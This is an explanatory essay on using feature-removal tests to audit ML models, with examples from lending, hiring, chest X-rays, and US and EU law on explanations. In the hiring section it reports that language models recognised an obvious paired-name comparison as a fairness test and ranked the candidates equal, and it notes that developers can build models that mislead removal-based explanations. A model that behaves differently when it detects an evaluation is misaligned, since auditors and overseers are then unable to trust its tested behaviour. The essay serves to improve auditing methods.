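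If a model's accuracy on a benchmark stays the same without the images, that accuracy doesn't show that the model understands images. But this doesn't prove that the model ignores an image when it has one, because the image and the wording of the question may each be enough to give the right answer. An investigator can test whether the model uses the image by swapping in one that changes the right answer. A model that answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana should, if it uses the image, answer "green" when shown an unripe one. A fall in accuracy when the images are removed is also ambiguous, because the model may decline to answer a question about a missing picture.

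### Unmarked gaps and familiar masks

Models can find it hard to identify deleted text even when they have the original for comparison. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with parts deleted, and asked them to list the missing parts. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% on a measure that penalises both missed deletions and false reports, although the documents averaged only about 5,000 tokens. They argue that models struggle because attention works by looking up tokens, and a gap has no token to look up. Models did better when a placeholder marked each gap. These results are from the first half of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

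A placeholder makes a gap easier to detect, but in a removal test the model may respond to the placeholder itself. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning the model to treat masks as a normal part of the input. They use RoBERTa, a language model whose original training already included some masked words. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of each text in the other half, anywhere from none to all of it. Averaged over 16 datasets, accuracy on intact text didn't fall. When every word is masked, a model can be expected to do no better than always guessing the most common class. An ordinarily trained model did worse than that, which suggests that the masks misled it, while the model trained with masks did about as well as such guessing.

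One experiment masked words in order of importance, as ranked by several attribution methods, and compared the loss of performance with that from masking at random. On film reviews, the average extra loss was 51.6 points for leave-one-out scores and 12.2 for gradients. But the leave-one-out scores distinguished words that supported the model's answer from words that counted against it, and these gradient scores did not. Without that distinction, the extra loss for leave-one-out fell to 16.6 points, so most of its advantage here came from including the direction of each word's effect.

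This kind of training suits text classifiers better than generative models, which usually have no mask token. For generative models, Madsen and colleagues suggest training with masked words or explaining in the prompt that a marker stands for redacted text. If retraining isn't possible, researchers can correct the outputs afterwards, as Sridhar and colleagues did for a language model given text with masked words.

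## What an audit can conclude from removing features

An auditor who removes a feature from a lender's model measures how the output changes, but usually wants to report something broader. "Postcode affects decisions" could mean that one applicant would get a different decision with another postcode, or that the model relies on postcode for applicants in general. "Race plays no part" could mean that the model doesn't use race, or that the lender treats people lawfully. These claims need different evidence, and an auditor often can't supply all of it.

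| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who must supply it |
|---|---|---|
| This output would change under this replacement | Two runs of the model in use, or repeated runs if its answers vary | Anyone who can submit inputs |
| The model uses this feature in general | Paired runs on a representative sample of real inputs | The lender provides the inputs and the auditor runs the test |
| The model does not use this feature | A limit on the size of any missed effect, from tests that include groups of features and can detect a known effect | The developer lists the inputs and opens the model to the auditor |
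| The decision was fair or lawful | Outcomes by group, the lender's reasons for using each feature, and a legal standard | The lender provides the records, and a regulator or court decides |

A removal test can establish how a particular replacement for a feature affects the model's output, provided the auditor states what the replacement was. One changed output also proves that the model uses the feature for at least one input. How often the model uses the feature depends on the applications the lender actually receives, so a test on invented applications can give the wrong frequency.

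No number of tests can prove that a complex model never uses a feature. The auditor can only report how large an effect the tests could have missed. A copy of the feature in another column can hide its effect, and so can a poor choice of inputs, as with the skin-lesion classifiers whose bias did not show on images without patches. A developer can sometimes prove that the column never reaches the model, which is stronger evidence than any test. Lenders can often prove this for race, but other columns may still carry information about race.

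### A lender that never asks about ethnicity

Suppose a city has two ethnic groups of equal size, A and B. In group A, 95% of people live in the north, and in group B, 95% live in the south. In both groups and both districts, half of the loan applicants earn £40,000 and half earn £60,000. The application form doesn't ask about ethnicity. The lender's model calculates

$$s = \frac{\text{income}}{10{,}000} + 2n,$$

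where $n$ is 1 for a northern postcode and 0 for a southern one, and approves the loan if $s$ is at least 6.

| Postcode | Income £40,000 | Income £60,000 | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6, approved | 8, approved | 100% |
| South | 4, refused | 6, approved | 50% |

The lender approves $0.95 \times 100\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 97.5\%$ of applicants from group A and 52.5% of those from group B. The groups have the same incomes, but their approval rates differ by 45 percentage points.

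The leave-one-out effect of ethnicity is zero for every applicant because ethnicity is not an input to the model. This zero is correct and supports the claim that the model doesn't use ethnicity directly, but it is not evidence that the lender treats the two groups alike.

The auditor learns much more by removing the postcode. If the auditor gives every applicant a northern postcode, the model approves everyone, and with a southern postcode it approves half of each group. The gap disappears either way, so the model produces all of it by using the postcode. Real data would rarely be this simple. Income, employer and school might each carry some information about ethnicity, so overwriting the postcode alone could leave most of the gap. The auditor would then need a measure of indirect influence, such as the one by Adler and colleagues.

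Attribution scores for the same model depend on which columns the auditor lists. Take a refused applicant from group B who lives in the south and earns £40,000. The decision is 0 and the average approval rate is 0.75, so the scores must add up to −0.75. If the auditor lists only income and postcode, each gets a Shapley value of −0.375. If the auditor adds ethnicity and uses conditional expectations, income gets −0.41, postcode −0.19 and ethnicity −0.15. With marginal expectations, ethnicity gets zero. Kumar and colleagues showed that adding an exact copy of a feature can change the scores in this way, and here a close stand-in has the same effect. The −0.15 comes from ethnicity's correlation with postcode, so an auditor should not report it as proof that the model uses ethnicity.

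Finding the 45-point gap requires knowing each applicant's ethnicity, which this lender has not collected. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, says in its preamble that deployers of high-risk systems, such as lenders, may exceptionally process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The Act had previously given this permission only to the providers of such systems. The preamble does not mention outside auditors, who may therefore need a provider or deployer to run the comparison.

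Even the gap between the groups doesn't show whether the decisions are fair. Suppose southern borrowers default twice as often as northern borrowers with the same income. The lender can argue that the postcode predicts repayment, and a critic can reply that payment history would predict it just as well with a smaller gap. If southern borrowers repay as reliably as northern ones, the lender can't make that argument. The model is the same in both cases, so every removal test on it gives the same result.

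### Changing the name on an application

A résumé rarely states the applicant's race, but the name can suggest it, and an auditor can change the name. Economists have long sent employers pairs of applications that differ only in the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they created four pairs of fictitious candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers gave each model one candidate at a time and asked for a yes or no on a phone interview.

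Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a yes, $c$ the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, and $n$ the total, here 24,024. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{share of answers changed} = \frac{b+c}{n}.$$

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443. The gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, and the answer differed in 5.8% of pairs. Gao and colleagues call this larger than the 1.6-point gap found within employers in a field experiment on large American companies, but other researchers cite 2.1 points from the same experiment.

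Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models to behave well have reversed the direction of the bias. The pattern fits that explanation, but only one of their models dates from before 2024.

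The average gap can be much smaller than the share of decisions that a name changes. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap of the newer models, at 3.01 points, but its answer differed in 15.2% of pairs. About 80% of those differences cancelled out in the average. Names can therefore change many individual decisions even if the gap is zero. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries written by language models, where the name affected how favourably a summary framed the same content without consistently harming one group.

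Some of the changed answers may be noise, because a language model can answer identical requests differently even with settings meant to prevent this. Submitting the same application twice under the same name would show how often that happens.

### How to report a null result

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) show what it takes to support a claim that a model does not respond to a feature. They tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and emergency-room cases under names that signalled race and gender. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

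Finding no effect from names could mean either that the models ignored them or that the test was too weak. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted known disparities in the emergency-room rankings and tested whether the analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. They also chose in advance the size of effect they wanted to rule out in the rankings: 0.067 positions, the largest found in an earlier study of charitable aid. In hiring, the data ruled out a penalty that large against Black applicants. In lending and emergency care, the data did not rule out an effect of that size, because the smallest effects the test could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively.

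The ratings were less clear. Job applicants with Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher on average, with a margin of error that only just excluded zero before correction. Vohra and Ravikiran rightly report that this result fell short of their threshold, not that there was no effect.

The study also found that an obvious test doesn't reveal how models treat names. When four applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show special care about race. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the applications also differed in quality, the models mentioned such a test in only 2% of their answers, so only these rankings could show how the models treat names when they have a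 reason to choose.

### What a changed name stands for

Changing the name on a résumé changes a signal from which a reader may infer the applicant's race, not the race itself, and the same signal may suggest education, income or citizenship. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) checked what models inferred from résumés that also listed pronouns and memberships of associations. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. In such an audit, the White version may serve more as a baseline with no group marked than as a member of another group.

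Other details can change along with the name. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, mostly older ones such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary. Each model acted as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the male and female versions also differed in wording. For example, they described men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic".

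Keita and colleagues varied the gender-coded wording separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 of the résumés, using four of the models. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in four, and where this effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three-fifths of the gap. An auditor who changed everything at once could report that the model responds to the combined cues, but not that it responds to gender alone.

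The result also depends on the question the model is given. Most of the newer models in the study by Gao and colleagues favoured women when deciding whom to interview, while every model tested by Keita and colleagues estimated higher salaries for men. An audit of one task therefore can't replace an audit of the other, even for the same employer.

Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to many large companies, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. A name test could help show whether such software treats otherwise identical applicants differently, but not whether a criterion applied to everyone, such as a gap in employment, excludes more people from one group.

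### Diagnosing disease with the lungs hidden

In medicine, auditors can remove the part of an image that a diagnosis ought to depend on. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from a public collection called PadChest. They trained the same type of network on five versions of the images:

- the full image
- the image with the lungs cut out along their outline
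- the image with a rectangle around the lungs cut out
- the lungs alone
- the rectangle alone.

Performance here means the AUC, which is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

For effusion (fluid around the lungs), every network scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on images masked the same way as its training images. Even with the whole rectangle cut out, the lowest score for any of the five diseases was 0.74, for pneumonia. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found only 2 of 35 cases of disease. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which was still visible when only the lungs were removed.

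A network can learn to detect pneumonia from the edge of an X-ray only if something there tends to accompany the diagnosis in the collection. Such a pattern is a shortcut, since it predicts the label without being a sign of the disease. Earlier studies found that networks recognised collapsed lungs by the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. In PadChest, Sourget and colleagues found cases where pacemakers raised the score for an enlarged heart. Some information about the patient may also remain visible. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. The networks given images without lungs did better, so these three facts don't explain all of their success.

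Relevant features, such as fluid, can show beyond the outline of the lungs, which is one reason for also cutting out a rectangle. The rectangle's size could still reveal the size of the lungs, and a collapsed lung is smaller. Sourget and colleagues showed in a separate experiment on eye images that size can be informative. When they slightly enlarged the visible area for only the healthy or only the diseased eyes, one network separated the two groups perfectly.

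Tests on another hospital's images support the idea that the shortcuts are specific to the collection used for training. On full images from that hospital, the networks trained with the lungs hidden scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on the five diseases. But scores also fell for the networks trained on full images, to between 0.56 and 0.72, so hiding the lungs does not explain all of the decline.

These results show that the data contains a shortcut, but not that an ordinary network uses it, because a network trained on images without lungs could only use the surroundings. Sourget and colleagues therefore also tested the networks trained on full images, masking only the test images. For every disease, these networks did better without the lungs than with the lungs alone. This is evidence that they used the surroundings, although they may also have done worse on the lungs alone because they weren't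 trained on images with a black background. The result doesn't show that they made no use of the lungs, since either region alone may have been enough for a good score. An auditor could report that the networks' accuracy on PadChest is not evidence that they recognise disease in the lungs.

An earlier study found a shortcut that came from how researchers had assembled their data. In 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 using X-rays of the disease from one collection and X-rays of healthy lungs and pneumonia from others. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, blacked out the middle of the images, hiding most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which of four collections each image came from. The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections. Since all the COVID-19 images came from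 one collection, a network could seem to diagnose the disease by recognising their source. When Maguolo and Nanni trained a network to detect COVID-19 and tested it against healthy and pneumonia images from a collection it had not seen, the AUC was between 0.36 and 0.68.

Auditors can also add signs of a disease to an image and check whether the predicted probabilities of other diseases change. *RoentMod* (2025) did this to healthy chest X-rays with an image generator, and those probabilities changed in every model tested. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. *RoentMod* interprets this as probable shortcut learning, which is reasonable if the generator changed nothing else in the images.

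### What access an auditor needs

An auditor can test a single replacement just by submitting inputs and reading the outputs, as long as the system tested is the one people actually face. For a credit model, that system includes the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. For a language model, it includes the instructions and output format the employer uses. Vohra and Ravikiran stress that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests.

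Auditors can't assume that a model behaves the same way under test as in use. Kumar and colleagues point out that developers can build models that make removal-based explanations misleading. An auditor should therefore choose the inputs independently, keep them close to real applications, and compare the model's outputs with logged decisions on the same cases. Those logs have to come from the lender, or from a regulator with the power to demand them.

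To make claims about a model's general use, an auditor needs a sample of real applications and, to compare groups, reliable information about who belongs to which group. To support a claim that the model does not use a feature, the auditor also needs the full list of columns, because an unlisted copy of the feature can keep the output unchanged. Access to the training data helps the auditor find proxies, and with access to the weights the auditor can check whether another part of the model compensates when a feature is removed. If the developer allows only a few hundred queries, the auditor can report what those queries showed but cannot conclude that the model ignores race.

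If the developer retrains the model after the first audit, the auditor needs continued access, because the first audit's result may not hold for the new version. This follows from the fairness-audit theorem of Caraker and colleagues.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal ones. A removal test can help find them, because a feature whose replacement would have reversed the refusal is a natural candidate. But the test can't identify the main reason without a rule for choosing replacements.

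In the lending example, the refused applicant would have been approved with either an income of £60,000 or a northern postcode, and the two features have equal Shapley values of −0.375. Nothing in the model justifies naming one as the principal reason and leaving out the other. Conditional scores would create a worse problem if the lender listed ethnicity as a feature, because the notice could then give ethnicity as a reason even though the model doesn't use it as an input.

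Caraker and colleagues point out that retraining can also change the top reason when income and debt are strongly correlated. This doesn't make a notice about the current model wrong, but an applicant who spends a year raising their income may then face a retrained model that puts more weight on debt.

An accurate notice also doesn't show that the refusal was lawful. The Act separately prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, and "postcode" could be the true reason for a refusal even if the lender isn't allowed to use it.

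### Explaining automated decisions in Europe

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the dispute in February 2025 (case C-203/22). According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that makes such an assessment to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise or intelligible explanation.

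The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. This is very close to what a removal test measures. The lender could tell the refused borrower that the same application with an income of £60,000 would have succeeded. The borrower can check this by asking the lender to run the model again, and doesn't need to understand an attribution score.

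A removal test can't fulfil the rest of the duty. A complete account of which data the company used can't leave out a feature just because changing it alone had no effect, since another feature may have compensated for the change. Explaining how the company used the data means describing the procedure, including any cut-off or manual check. The variation is also in the data, and changing the person's circumstances may have a different effect. For example, someone who moves north may also pay a higher rent, so a model that considers rent could still refuse them.

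The ruling also requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data to give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person who asked for the explanation may see. National law can't automatically exclude the right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is involved.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including systems for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in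 Mishcon's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, according to the text on activeMind.legal, so many fully automated decisions may fall under the General Data Protection Regulation instead.

It is unclear whether people can already use this right. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, along with most of the AI Act, but the amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules on classifying these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 (*Article 113*). A right that depends on a system being high-risk may have little practical effect until then.

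The duty falls on the deployer, such as a bank, which may have bought the model from another company and have no access to its internals. The bank can still change the inputs and report how the score changes, which may help to identify the main elements of the decision. This doesn't show the system's role in the procedure, because a loan officer may follow the score, overrule it or never look at it. To test that role, the bank would have to vary the score and keep the application the same, for example by giving officers the same files with different scores and comparing their decisions.
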